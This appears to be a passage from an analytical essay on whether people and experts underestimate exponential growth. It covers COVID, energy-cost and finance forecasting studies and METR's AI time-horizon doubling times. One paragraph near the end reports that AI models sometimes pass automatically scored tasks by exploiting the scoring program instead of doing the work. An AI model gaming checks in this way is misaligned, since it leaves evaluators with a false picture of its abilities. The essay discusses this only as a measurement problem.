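Recchia and colleagues estimated the number of infections by dividing the death count by a fatality rate from Imperial College London, so the infection and death figures aren't independent tests.

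Numeracy and subject knowledge had different effects. At 30 deaths per 1,000 infections, the numerate laypeople's 25,000 deaths would require about 830,000 infections, almost exactly their median answer. The match is only suggestive, because medians of separate questions needn't fit together this way. Still, the numerate laypeople seem to have reasoned consistently from a fatality rate that was far too high, which makes them more like Ben than Ana in the earlier example. The experts' biggest advantage was knowing a better rate.

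The experts were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked for a range with a 75% chance of containing each outcome. For deaths, only 36% of experts gave a range that contained the outcome, compared with 16% of numerate laypeople and 10% of all laypeople. Well-calibrated experts would have captured three of the four outcomes on average, but these experts captured 1.8. The survey asked for a single best guess before the range, which tends to pull the range towards the guess and may have made everyone look more overconfident. The experts also had little reason to work hard on an informal questionnaire, and probably few of them ran a model.

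The experts' low death forecasts are not evidence of exponential growth bias. When they answered, the United Kingdom was already in lockdown, and the total for the year depended on how long restrictions lasted and whether a second wave followed. Compounding the growth rate of early April for almost nine months would not have given the right answer. An expert who guessed 30,000 may have compounded correctly and expected the country to keep the virus under control.

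Short-range forecasts made while cases were still multiplying are a better test. Recchia and colleagues describe an American survey of 18 infectious disease modellers on 16 and 17 March 2020. The modellers' combined 80% range for reported cases on 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, but the actual count was 33,404. Their range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061. For 15 of the 18 modellers, the 29 March count was above their own highest estimate.

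Here the modellers did underestimate fast growth, even though they were forecasting less than two weeks ahead. But between those two dates the top of their range rose 3.4-fold, not far below the actual 4.2-fold increase, and more than half of the final gap between the top of their range and the actual count already existed on 22 March. Reported cases also depend on how many people get tested, so a modeller who judged the speed of the virus's spread well could still have forecast too few cases. The same group did well over the longer term. Its 80% range for American deaths in 2020 was 195,000 to 1.2 million, which included the actual total of 379,705.

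Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. When Ebola spread in 2014, published forecasts from experts and models were mostly too high, and only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Even among the seven predictions that reviewers classed as best-case scenarios, four were too high. A general inability to grasp compounding would not produce overestimates.

Comparisons with models are also evidence against faulty compounding as the main problem. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises three studies, one on influenza-like illness in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Europe, in which people tended to predict case numbers better than models did. In the two COVID-19 studies, the models' combined forecast predicted deaths better than the combined human forecast. Both patterns held when the researchers counted only self-declared experts. Models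 don't make arithmetic mistakes, so if those mistakes were the main source of error in human forecasts, people should have done worse than the models on cases too.

### Energy costs and solar power

Forecasting other technologies is closer to forecasting AI, because progress depends on investment and invention and forecasters may have decades of measurements to extrapolate. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts find many expert judgments inaccurate and often seriously overconfident.

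Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts from experts and from simple trend models against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts started from various earlier years. Some models used Moore's law, here the assumption that cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

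The models did better than the experts at capturing the 2019 costs within their ranges, and their central forecasts were closer. But all the methods underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces.

A model that extends a constant percentage growth rate compounds correctly, so when it underestimated progress, the pace must have risen above the rate in its data. This presumably surprised the experts too, so only the amount by which their errors exceeded the model's needs another explanation.

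Linearizing probably doesn't explain why experts forecast costs that were too high, because it makes forecasts of a falling cost too low. Suppose a device costs $100 and gets 15% cheaper each year. After five years it costs $44. Someone who linearizes subtracts $15 every year and forecasts $25, which overestimates progress. Experts whose forecasts were too high must have been doing something else, such as assuming a slower percentage decline or a minimum price. Their overly cautious cost forecasts therefore aren't evidence that technology experts extrapolate in straight lines.

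Concern for their reputations may also keep experts from forecasting large changes. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar power has already achieved one. An 80% fall over a decade is about 15% a year, which sounds much less outlandish. An expert who has no difficulty with compounding might therefore state the yearly rate freely but hesitate to state the future cost it implies.

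Trend models need past data, so their advantage over experts doesn't extend to technologies too new to have any. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release on the study from the research centre CMCC, notes that expert judgment is often the only source available before anyone has collected data on a technology. The comparison with Meng and colleagues' models is fairer for AI quantities with several years of consistent measurements, such as training compute.

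Linearizing the growth of installed solar power would make forecasts of it too low. The best-known low forecasts are from the International Energy Agency, whose projections repeatedly fell short of actual solar growth. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy-economy models in general have systematically underestimated the deployment of renewables and overestimated their cost.

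Defenders of the agency reply that many of these projections are policy scenarios, not forecasts. A policy scenario estimates what would happen under a stated set of policies, such as those governments have already adopted. If governments then do more to support solar power, the projection will be too low even if it was correct for the policies it assumed.

This answers anyone who treats the projections as the agency's best guesses, but it doesn't settle whether the models were sound. Rerunning a model with the policies that governments actually adopted would show how much of the gap policy explains. If the result were still too low, the model must have had the wrong costs or growth limits built in. These two errors also reinforce each other, because under Wright's law a model that projects too little construction will also project costs that fall too slowly, and those high costs then hold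 down projected construction. Whatever caused the gap, the projections come from a computer model, so they are weak evidence about how people extrapolate by intuition.

### When a low forecast is sensible

The psychologists Harvey and Reimers argued in 2013 that trend damping may be an adaptation to environments in which growth usually slows. Epidemics run out of people to infect and new products run out of buyers, so someone who has watched many of them level off has good reason to expect the next one to do the same, even if the data so far show no slowing.

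Suppose five quantities are doubling every year. Four will double twice more and stop, and the fifth will double six more times, but nobody can tell which is which. A forecaster who predicts 4-fold growth for each will be right about four and 16 times too low about the fifth. Anyone who later studies only the fifth will find a large underestimate. Solar power, COVID-19 and AI attract attention partly because they outgrew expectations, so a collection of famous failures will exaggerate how often low forecasts are wrong.

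The 4-fold forecast isn't best for every purpose, though. The average growth of the five quantities is 16-fold, because the fifth grows 64-fold. Someone who has to prepare for the largest outcome would be underprepared if they relied on the typical one. An expert can cover both by giving a wide enough range, but the experts on COVID-19 and energy tended to give ranges that were too narrow.

Expecting growth to slow gives the wrong answer when the question fixes the growth rate, as the questions about interest and economic growth did. The answer is wrong even if people expect a slowdown because they have adapted to settings where growth usually slows. The same habit could improve an AI forecaster's predictions on average but still mislead them about AI.

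Researchers could separate compounding errors from beliefs about the future by asking an expert what level a quantity will reach, and then what level it would reach if it kept doubling at a stated pace. A low answer to the second question shows faulty compounding, since the question rules out a slowdown. If the second answer is correct and the first is much lower, the expert is in Ben's position or Chloe's, and asking for the current doubling time would show which.

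Testing whether damping is an adaptation would take a different experiment, in which researchers show one group many series that flatten and another group many that keep growing, and let both see how each series turned out. If people adapt to their surroundings, the second group should come to damp less than the first, whereas if they can't compound, both groups should keep guessing low.

Testing whether experts are right to damp their forecasts would require choosing a broad set of growing quantities before their outcomes are known, then scoring forecasts of all of them. Well-adapted experts would guess too high about as often as too low. The overestimates for Ebola and underestimates for COVID-19 are a tiny sample, and they look more like the difficulty of predicting when growth will stop than a constant bias. The forecasts of technology costs are stronger evidence of bias because nearly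 all the errors ran in the same direction, but the six technologies shared one energy sector and one wave of supportive policy, so the errors may not be independent.

Experts can make their case easier to judge by naming what will slow the growth and when. Gambhir did part of this when he warned in Quartz that solar prices might hit a floor. Prices had risen slightly in early 2021 after polysilicon, a key material, became much more expensive. Anyone can check whether such a shortage lasts and whether prices resume their fall when it ends.

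## Experiments on how the question is asked

An expert's forecast depends on the form of the question as well as on what the expert believes about future growth. People who are told a percentage growth rate give very different answers from people who are told the equivalent doubling time.

### Percentages and doubling times

Schonger and Sele (2020) made the most direct comparison in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. They tested 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, early in the pandemic. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the most common subjects among participants were law, medicine and architecture.

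The students all read about a country with 974 cases of an infectious disease. Some learned that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others that they were doubling every 3 days, which is the same speed. If the country took measures such as social distancing, growth would slow to 9% a day, or one doubling every 8 days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, while others estimated how long cases would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked for intuitive answers without a calculator and paid everyone the same fee, so nobody earned more by using one.

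| What students estimated | Correct answer | Median, given percentages | Median, given doubling times | Share underestimating growth (percentages / doubling times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% / 41% |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% / 67% |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% / 87% |
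| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 | 54% / 28% |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 | 42% / 21% |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 | 50 | 44% / 36% |

When the growth rate was given as a percentage, the median student's estimate for the fast outbreak was 1.5% of the correct figure. The median estimate was 17 times higher when students saw a doubling time instead, but that was still a quarter of the correct figure. For slow growth, the median estimate with doubling times was slightly too high.

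Neither of the main formulas for the bias predicts such a large improvement. Wagenaar and Sagaria's predicts none, and Levy and Tasoff's predicts too little. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, an answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.3. Someone with that α who thinks in three-day doublings should say about 20,000, far short of 256,000.

A simpler explanation is that people can double a number in their heads but can't raise 1.26 to the power of 30. Both medians look like mental doubling. Thirty days contain 3.75 eight-day doublings, and rounding that to four gives about 15,600. Doubling 1,000 eight times gives 256,000, so the median student may have stopped two doublings early. This is a guess from two medians, but it would explain why the wording helped so much.

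Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, reanalysed the same answers, so the finding rests on a single experiment. They suggest that people convert percentages into doubling times with the rule of 72, which uses 72 instead of Marginal Revolution's 70. The rule works well for the growth rates in the experiment, giving doubling times of 2.8 and 8 days, but it fails at the yearly rates common in AI. For growth of 700% a year, it gives a doubling time of about five weeks, but the true figure is four months.

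The question about avoided cases was the hardest, although its answer is the difference between the fast and slow outbreaks. Among students who saw this question first, 66% of the percentage group and 76% of the doubling-time group contradicted themselves by giving an answer smaller than the gap between their own two later forecasts. In the doubling-time group, a gap that was 100 cases wider went with an answer only 14 cases higher when this question came first, compared with 81 cases higher when the two forecasts came first. Someone who wants to know how much a slowdown in AI progress would matter should therefore ask for the level with and without the slowdown, then subtract.

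Knowing about the bias didn't prevent it. At the end, Schonger and Sele showed the students the fast-growth question again and asked how most others had answered it. Among those who had estimated cases, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought the others had guessed too low. They were right, but most had also guessed too low themselves. Some may have thought of the problem only when asked about the others, after they had given their own answers. Even so, a warning at the top of a survey is unlikely to help much unless it comes with a better method.

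### Asking when instead of how much

The students who estimated a time did far better than those who estimated the number of cases. Their median answer for when the millionth case would occur was 30 days, which is correct. A student who treated growth of 26% a day as linear would have answered more than ten years. This fits the result from Utrecht, where students judged falling series more accurately when they had to name a year.

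The comparison makes the time question look somewhat better than it is. Schonger and Sele counted any underestimate of growth as biased, however small, so an answer of 990,000 cases was counted as biased while a rounded answer of 30 days wasn't. Students who were asked the time question could also see from its mention of a million cases that the outbreak would become very large, a hint that students who estimated cases didn't have.

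A time question can also seem to reduce bias more than it does, because people stay close to a number they have just seen. McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2019), in *Underestimation of money growth and pensions*, asked 96 people in Dublin to compare two savers who would have the same amount at 65. One group estimated how much the later starter had to save, and the other estimated how late a person who saved more could start. People asked about money underestimated growth in 67% of answers about lump sums and 74% of those about regular savings, compared with 55% and 59% for people asked about time.

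But the time answers were no more precise, and more of them made no sense. In 18% of them, the person who saved more started earlier than the other saver, while 8% of the money answers contained the equivalent mistake. McGowan and colleagues suspect that people started from the figure on the screen and adjusted it too little. This would make their sums of money too small, which counts as underestimating growth, and their starting ages too low, which counts as overestimating it.

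Questions about AI can have the same problem. Suppose a survey gives the current time horizon and asks what it will be at the end of 2028. An expert who stays too close to the current figure will forecast too little growth. If the survey instead asks when the horizon will reach a month of work, an expert who stays too close to today's date will forecast growth that is too fast. Asking for a date would then produce forecasts of faster growth even if the expert understood growth no better.

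### Numbers, graphs and logarithmic scales

Presentation also matters when people have to work out the growth rate from past data. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed 334 online workers from 43 countries three weekly totals of coronavirus cases, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to predict the next two (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). The totals came from Germany, France, Spain and the United States, but participants didn't know which country. They had a minute for each task and could earn a bonus for answers within 5% of the true figure.

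For the later stage of the outbreaks, the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000 cases, while the actual averages were 17,450 and 55,934. Banerjee and colleagues measured the error on a logarithmic scale where 0 means a correct prediction and 1 means the participant expected no further growth. The average error was 0.48 with graphs and 0.37 with numbers, so people anticipated about 52% and 63% of the exponent, respectively.

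Participants also did better with numbers than with graphs in Wagenaar and Sagaria's 1975 experiment, but the fractions there were only 0.04 and 0.20. Banerjee and colleagues' participants may have done better than those in 1975 because they saw only three figures, which also led to higher answers in the Leiden experiments, or because they knew how the virus was spreading. The outbreaks didn't grow by a constant factor, so part of the shortfall may come from changes that participants couldn't reasonably have foreseen. That doesn't affect the comparison between numbers and graphs, because Banerjee and colleagues assigned the formats at random.

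Living through fast growth didn't seem to reduce the bias. Participants from countries with at least 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than those from countries with fewer than 100. Keren found the reverse among Israelis used to high inflation. Banerjee and colleagues speculate that hope or official reassurance contributed to their result.

How much a falling graph helps depends on how fast the growth is. In the chart comparisons by Timmers and Wagenaar, students strongly favoured the falling curve when growth was steep, but showed no preference when it was slow. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that falling curves help because most of the drop, including the sharpest bend, lies in the part people can already see, while a rising exponential climbs most steeply later. A survey on AI could therefore ask about the falling cost of a fixed amount of computing instead of the rising amount that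 a dollar buys.

A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a nearly straight line, which people only have to extend. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021), 122 volunteers read an explanation of logarithmic scales, then saw the first 20 days of made-up epidemics and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Each saw five epidemics, with average daily growth from 31% to 38%, on both linear and logarithmic scales. The vertical axis ended at either 1,000 cases, which suited the data, or 10,000, as it might if the chart also showed a country with a larger outbreak.

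At 31% growth, estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct, and at 34% they were still clearly better than those from ordinary charts. Above that, they were mostly better only than estimates from ordinary charts with the taller axis, which squashed the early growth into the bottom of the chart. The fastest epidemics also had the highest totals on day 30, up to 10,000 cases compared with 2,000 for the slowest, so the experiment can't show whether the logarithmic scale helped less because growth was faster or because the answer was a larger number.

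The accuracy at 31% may also be partly luck. Hutzler and colleagues made growth slow down over the 30 days to imitate the real pandemic, so the line flattened slightly even on a logarithmic scale. Someone who extended it straight would have guessed too high, and a habit of guessing low could have cancelled some of that error.

But many people can't read values from logarithmic graphs. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) tested 95 students in Vilnius, about half studying foreign languages and the rest computer science. The students saw invented daily coronavirus cases for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic on one kind of scale.

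| Task | Correct on ordinary scale | Correct on logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read one day's cases | 86% | 42% |
| Say which of two periods had the larger increase | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a smaller outbreak would follow | 60% | 96% |

Students' most common mistake was reading a logarithmic axis as an ordinary one. A point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 stands for about 300, but many students said 500. The logarithmic scale made it much easier to recognise that the Czech outbreak was following Spain's path a few days behind. When students predicted case numbers, though, they guessed too low from the ordinary graph and too high from the logarithmic one.

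Computer science students did no better than language students at first, although they were more confident and found the tasks easier. After two slides of instruction, the share who could read a value from the logarithmic graph rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students and from 50% to 58% among language students. Everyone answered the same questions again on graphs with extra labels and gridlines, which may explain some of the improvement. But both groups saw the same additions, so the larger gain among computer science students suggests that mathematical training makes it easier to learn to use these graphs.

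Professional ecologists also interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes weren't logarithmic, according to a 2018 study by Menge and colleagues that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite. On METR's logarithmic chart, the point halfway between 1 hour and 10 hours is 3.2 hours. An expert who reads it as 5.5 hours, the midpoint on a linear scale, overestimates the model's time horizon by 0.8 doublings, or more than five months of progress if horizons double every 207 days. Printing the values beside the points would prevent this and still let the expert see the slope.

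### Asking for share prices or for returns

People in the Swiss experiment knew the growth rate and had to work out its consequences, whereas AI experts asked for a doubling time have to estimate the rate itself. The closest experiments to this come from finance, where forecasters can state either a future share price or a return (the percentage gain or loss). Established surveys use both formats. Forecasters give price levels in the Livingston Survey of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and company finance chiefs give returns in a survey run by Duke University and *CFO Magazine*.

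*Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, by Glaser, Langer and colleagues, tested whether asking for prices or returns affects what people expect. People who forecast returns were more inclined to extend the past trend than those who forecast prices. A later paper, *Thinking About Prices versus Thinking About Returns in Financial Markets* (Glaser, Iliewa and Weber, 2016), tested the effects of the question and the chart separately. In three studies, people expected higher returns when asked for returns than when asked for prices, but lower returns after seeing a bar chart of past returns than after seeing a line chart of past prices. Financial professionals were also susceptible. People who more habitually checked their first intuition were less affected.

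Turning a forecast price into a return over the same period takes one division, so faulty compounding is unlikely to explain why the two formats produce different forecasts. The format probably changes which part of the past people think about. When the format alone changes the average forecast, at least one format must be producing biased answers, but comparing them can't show which. Higher forecasts are more accurate only if prices then rise enough to justify them.

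Asking for returns instead of prices can even do harm when forecasts influence the outcome. *Forecasting returns instead of prices exacerbates financial bubbles* (2023) studies this in an experimental market where participants' forecasts affect the prices they are trying to predict, and reports that asking for returns makes bubbles worse.

A question that encourages people to extend a trend will improve their forecasts if the trend continues and worsen them if it stops. If AI experts forecast faster growth when asked for doubling times than when asked for levels, that difference alone won't show that the doubling times are more accurate. A survey that asks for a doubling time next to a chart of past doubling times would also change both what experts are asked and what they are shown, and in finance those two changes had opposite effects.

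### Doubling time as a unit

Doubling times avoid the confusion between growing *by* 200% and growing *to* 200%, and people can apply them by counting doublings. Fast growth is also easier to picture as "doubling every four months" than as "700% a year". But doubling times have several drawbacks as a unit for forecasts.

A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so an expert who expects AI to speed up has to lower the figure, and a hurried one may raise it by mistake. A one-month change also affects the growth rate far more when the doubling time is 4 months than when it is 12.

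If growth stops, the doubling time is infinite, which an expert can't enter on a form. An expert who sees a real chance that progress will stall therefore can't give a finite upper limit for the doubling time. Doubling times of ten and twenty years both mean almost no growth, though one is twice the other, and a few very long answers can dominate an average.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that doubling times should be used only for exponential growth, because for any other kind the doubling time keeps changing. This rule is too strict for forecasting, where a forecast of doubling "every five months during 2027" has a clear meaning whatever happens in 2028. But the objection does apply to a survey that accepts a single doubling time as the answer for several years.

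Suppose an expert expects the time horizon to double every 4 months in the first year, every 6 months in the second and every 12 months in the third. That makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 doublings, or 64-fold growth. A single doubling time of 6 months gives the same total after three years, but only 4-fold growth in the first year, when the expert expects 8-fold.

Doublings per year make this much easier. The expert would answer 3, 2 and 1. Larger numbers mean faster growth, equal steps mean equal changes in pace on a logarithmic scale, a halt is 0, and a decline is negative. Chloe, who expects progress to follow the 207-day trend for under nine months and then stop, could answer about 1.3 doublings for the first year and 0 for the second. Ranges are simpler too. An expert who expects 3 doublings a year, give or take 1, would otherwise have to give a doubling time of 4 months with a lopsided range of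 3 to 6 months.

Doublings per year can also be misread, since a careless reader may take three doublings a year to mean 3-fold growth rather than 8-fold. Fractions are awkward too, because few people know offhand that 1.5 doublings is 2.8-fold growth. None of the experiments described here tested this unit, so its advantages are mathematical, and people may still find doubling times easier to use. A survey could ask for doublings per year and immediately show the resulting doubling time and level, so that experts can correct an answer they didn't intend.

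### What carries over to AI experts

The Swiss question stated the growth rate, but an AI forecaster has to estimate it. Better wording can therefore correct Ana's compounding but not Ben's outdated rate. If the horizon doubles every 4 months and an expert thinks it doubles every 6, the expert will expect 16-fold growth in two years instead of 64-fold, even with perfect arithmetic.

The 17-fold improvement in the Swiss experiment is also a poor guide to how much a rate question would improve AI forecasts. The students had to do the multiplication themselves in both formats, whereas a survey that asks for a rate can have a computer do it. The remaining error then comes from the estimate of the rate, which the experiment didn't test.

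Experts may also have less compounding error to correct. McGowan and colleagues asked 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, nearly all academic researchers, what €1,000 would be worth after 30 years at 5%. They had 30 seconds and no calculator. The median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322, while members of the public who were asked similar questions mostly ignored compounding. The researchers may well have known about the bias, so they may have done better than other experts would. Even so, the middle half of their answers ranged from 58% to 393% of the correct value. The average answer from many such experts could therefore be accurate even when individual answers are far off.

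Difficulty reading logarithmic graphs seems more likely to carry over to AI experts, because it affected computer science students and professional ecologists. AI researchers see such graphs often, which probably helps, but the Vilnius students' confidence was no sign that they could read them. The finance results are also relevant, since the participants had to make their own forecasts and the wording affected them despite their professional experience.

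A direct test would give AI experts the same measurements and randomly assign them to forecast a future level, yearly doubling times or doublings per year. The organisers would convert every answer to a level and score it when the date arrived. As in a test of trend damping, they would need to include some quantities that slowed as well as some that kept growing. Otherwise, the wording that produced the highest forecasts would score best simply because its forecasts were high.

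## Measured doubling times of AI task length and computing power

Most AI experts who are asked in a survey for a rate of progress have already seen METR's chart of time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it endlessly on social media. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. In forecasting research, an "anchor" is a measured figure that an expert sees before giving a judgment. METR's doubling time probably acts as an anchor even in surveys that don't mention it, so it matters how METR gets the figure and how reliable it is.

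### From task times to a doubling time

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For the original chart, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took seconds, such as picking out the script from four file names, and the longest took 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as 2 hours long.

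AI models then tried each task about eight times. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h – log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(–x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the ratio for o3 is five, its curve gives success rates of 80% on 22-minute tasks, 50% on 110-minute tasks and 20% on tasks of about nine hours.

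The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts, which gave the interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval accounts for chance in which tasks the test included, but not for the possibility that the trend has changed.

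Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to measure a model's horizon. If the models had improved linearly, or not at all, the method would have shown that. They criticise several parts of METR's statistics but don't challenge the exponential growth.

### One measure, many doubling times

The doubling time depends heavily on the range of release dates that the line is fitted to. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days from all their models but 143 days from those released in 2024 alone. They got about 70 days when they applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, another set of software tasks. They suspect that the time estimates for the easier tasks in that set are too low, which would make progress look faster than it was.

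Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to that point, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the re-estimate on a larger set of tasks, gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day figure is shorter than either of Greenblatt's yearly estimates, so the models released after August 2025, the new tasks, or both must have shortened it. For the full period since 2019, the larger task set gave 196 days, close to the original 207.

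Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months.

METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and says that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He takes these figures from a report in The Information, so they are third-hand.

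Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of about 5 a year and the performance of leading AI supercomputers by a factor of about 2.5. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 157 and 276 days, respectively.

| Quantity and data | Source | Doubling time | Yearly growth factor | Growth over two years |
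|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 3.4 | 12-fold |
| 50% horizon, 2024 models only | Kwa and colleagues | 143 days | 5.9 | 34-fold |
| 50% horizon, since 2019, larger task set | *Time Horizon 1.1* | 196 days | 3.6 | 13-fold |
| 50% horizon, since 2023, larger task set | *Time Horizon 1.1* | 131 days | 6.9 | 48-fold |
| 50% horizon, since 2024, larger task set | *Time Horizon 1.1* | 89 days | 17 | 295-fold |
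| 80% horizon | UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 7.2 | 52-fold |
| Horizon, November 2026 update | Faisal | 3.6 months | 10 | 102-fold |
| Training compute of leading models | Epoch AI | 157 days | 5 | 25-fold |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | Epoch AI | 276 days | 2.5 | 6-fold |

Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, can grow faster than the speed of the computers because developers can also train for longer, keep more of the chips busy or spread the work over several sites. These methods have limits, since nobody will train a model for ten years. An expert who expects compute to keep growing fivefold a year should therefore be able to explain where the extra factor of two, beyond the growth in computer speed, will come from.

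Growth in compute doesn't convert directly into growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Compute is only one input to the capability that task length measures, and better training methods can increase that capability without extra compute.

### A wrong anchor compared with a wrong calculation

Suppose three forecasters start from a one-hour horizon and compound correctly for two years. If they use METR's doubling times of 207, 131 and 89 days, they forecast horizons of 12, 48 and 295 hours, respectively. The highest forecast is 26 times the lowest, although all three doubling times come from METR and differ mainly in when the measurement window starts.

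Linearizing often causes a smaller error than that. If the true doubling time is 131 days, two years contain about 5.6 doublings. Someone who adds the starting level once for each doubling period forecasts 6.6 hours, about a seventh of the correct 48 hours. With an α of 0.5 in Levy and Tasoff's formula, close to the American median, the forecast is 12 hours, a quarter of the correct figure. A forecaster who compounds correctly but assumes a doubling time of 207 days also gets 12 hours.

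If the true doubling time is 89 days, someone who adds the starting task length each period instead of doubling forecasts 9 hours rather than 295. This error is slightly larger than the one caused by assuming a 207-day doubling time. Using a spreadsheet removes the compounding error but doesn't correct a wrong doubling time.

The two errors can also partly cancel, which makes both harder to notice. Suppose the slow trend is right and the horizon will reach 12 hours. A forecaster who uses the 89-day doubling time but extrapolates linearly will forecast 9 hours, which will look fairly accurate even though both the rate and the method were wrong.

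It isn't obvious which time window an expert should use to estimate the doubling time. A short window follows the current pace more closely but includes fewer models, so one unusually good model affects the estimate more. If the pace has changed, a long window averages the old rate with the current one. Even the original data showed some sign of a change, as o3 lay further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

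Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, where tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, complicates the choice. They put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at a horizon of 4 minutes, and o3 had reached about 110 minutes by April 2025. Models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch in the years the shorter windows cover. Part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 may be an effect of the flat stretch, and that part wouldn't repeat at longer horizons.

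### How much the time horizon can bear

The measurements are weakest at the long end of the scale, where the newest models are. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's larger set, because too few people completed them or nobody tried. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides the set into 66 software actions that take less than a minute and 162 longer tasks, only 96 of which have measured lengths. The other 66 longer tasks make up 29% of the full set, so the estimates are all for longer tasks and cover about 40% of them.

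In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of its method, a main author of the original paper concedes that errors in the estimated task lengths could affect the trend. Random errors hardly change the doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But a colleague, Tom Cunningham, pointed out that systematic errors on the longest tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true lengths, for example, the newest horizons would include one doubling that never happened. Removing it from two years of 89-day doublings would raise the doubling time to 101 days.

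METR's chart could also understate the rate of progress if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded lengths of those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data and found the doubling time otherwise robust, but couldn't test whether this had happened. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's intervals for single models are very wide. The note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of three and a half doublings. The author writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

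METR must also decide how to count cheating. It scores its tasks automatically, and a model can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks, but a quarter of those passes are cheats. The model's 50% horizon is above eight hours if METR counts the cheats as successes, but below eight hours if it counts them as failures, because the success rate drops to 45%. A change in how often models cheat could therefore alter the measured trend even if their abilities stayed the same.

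All these numbers describe tasks like METR's. METR reported in its note that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A forecaster would therefore be wrong to read "a working week" as a claim about office work in general.

### Horizons inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that METR's chart is misleading even about AI research, the work that matters most for whether progress will speed up. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their staff's use of AI, and put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguously described or unsolvable tasks. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were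 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's.

Naam extrapolated those horizons rather than measuring them directly, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Some of the gap may come from applying that rule beyond the models it was based on.

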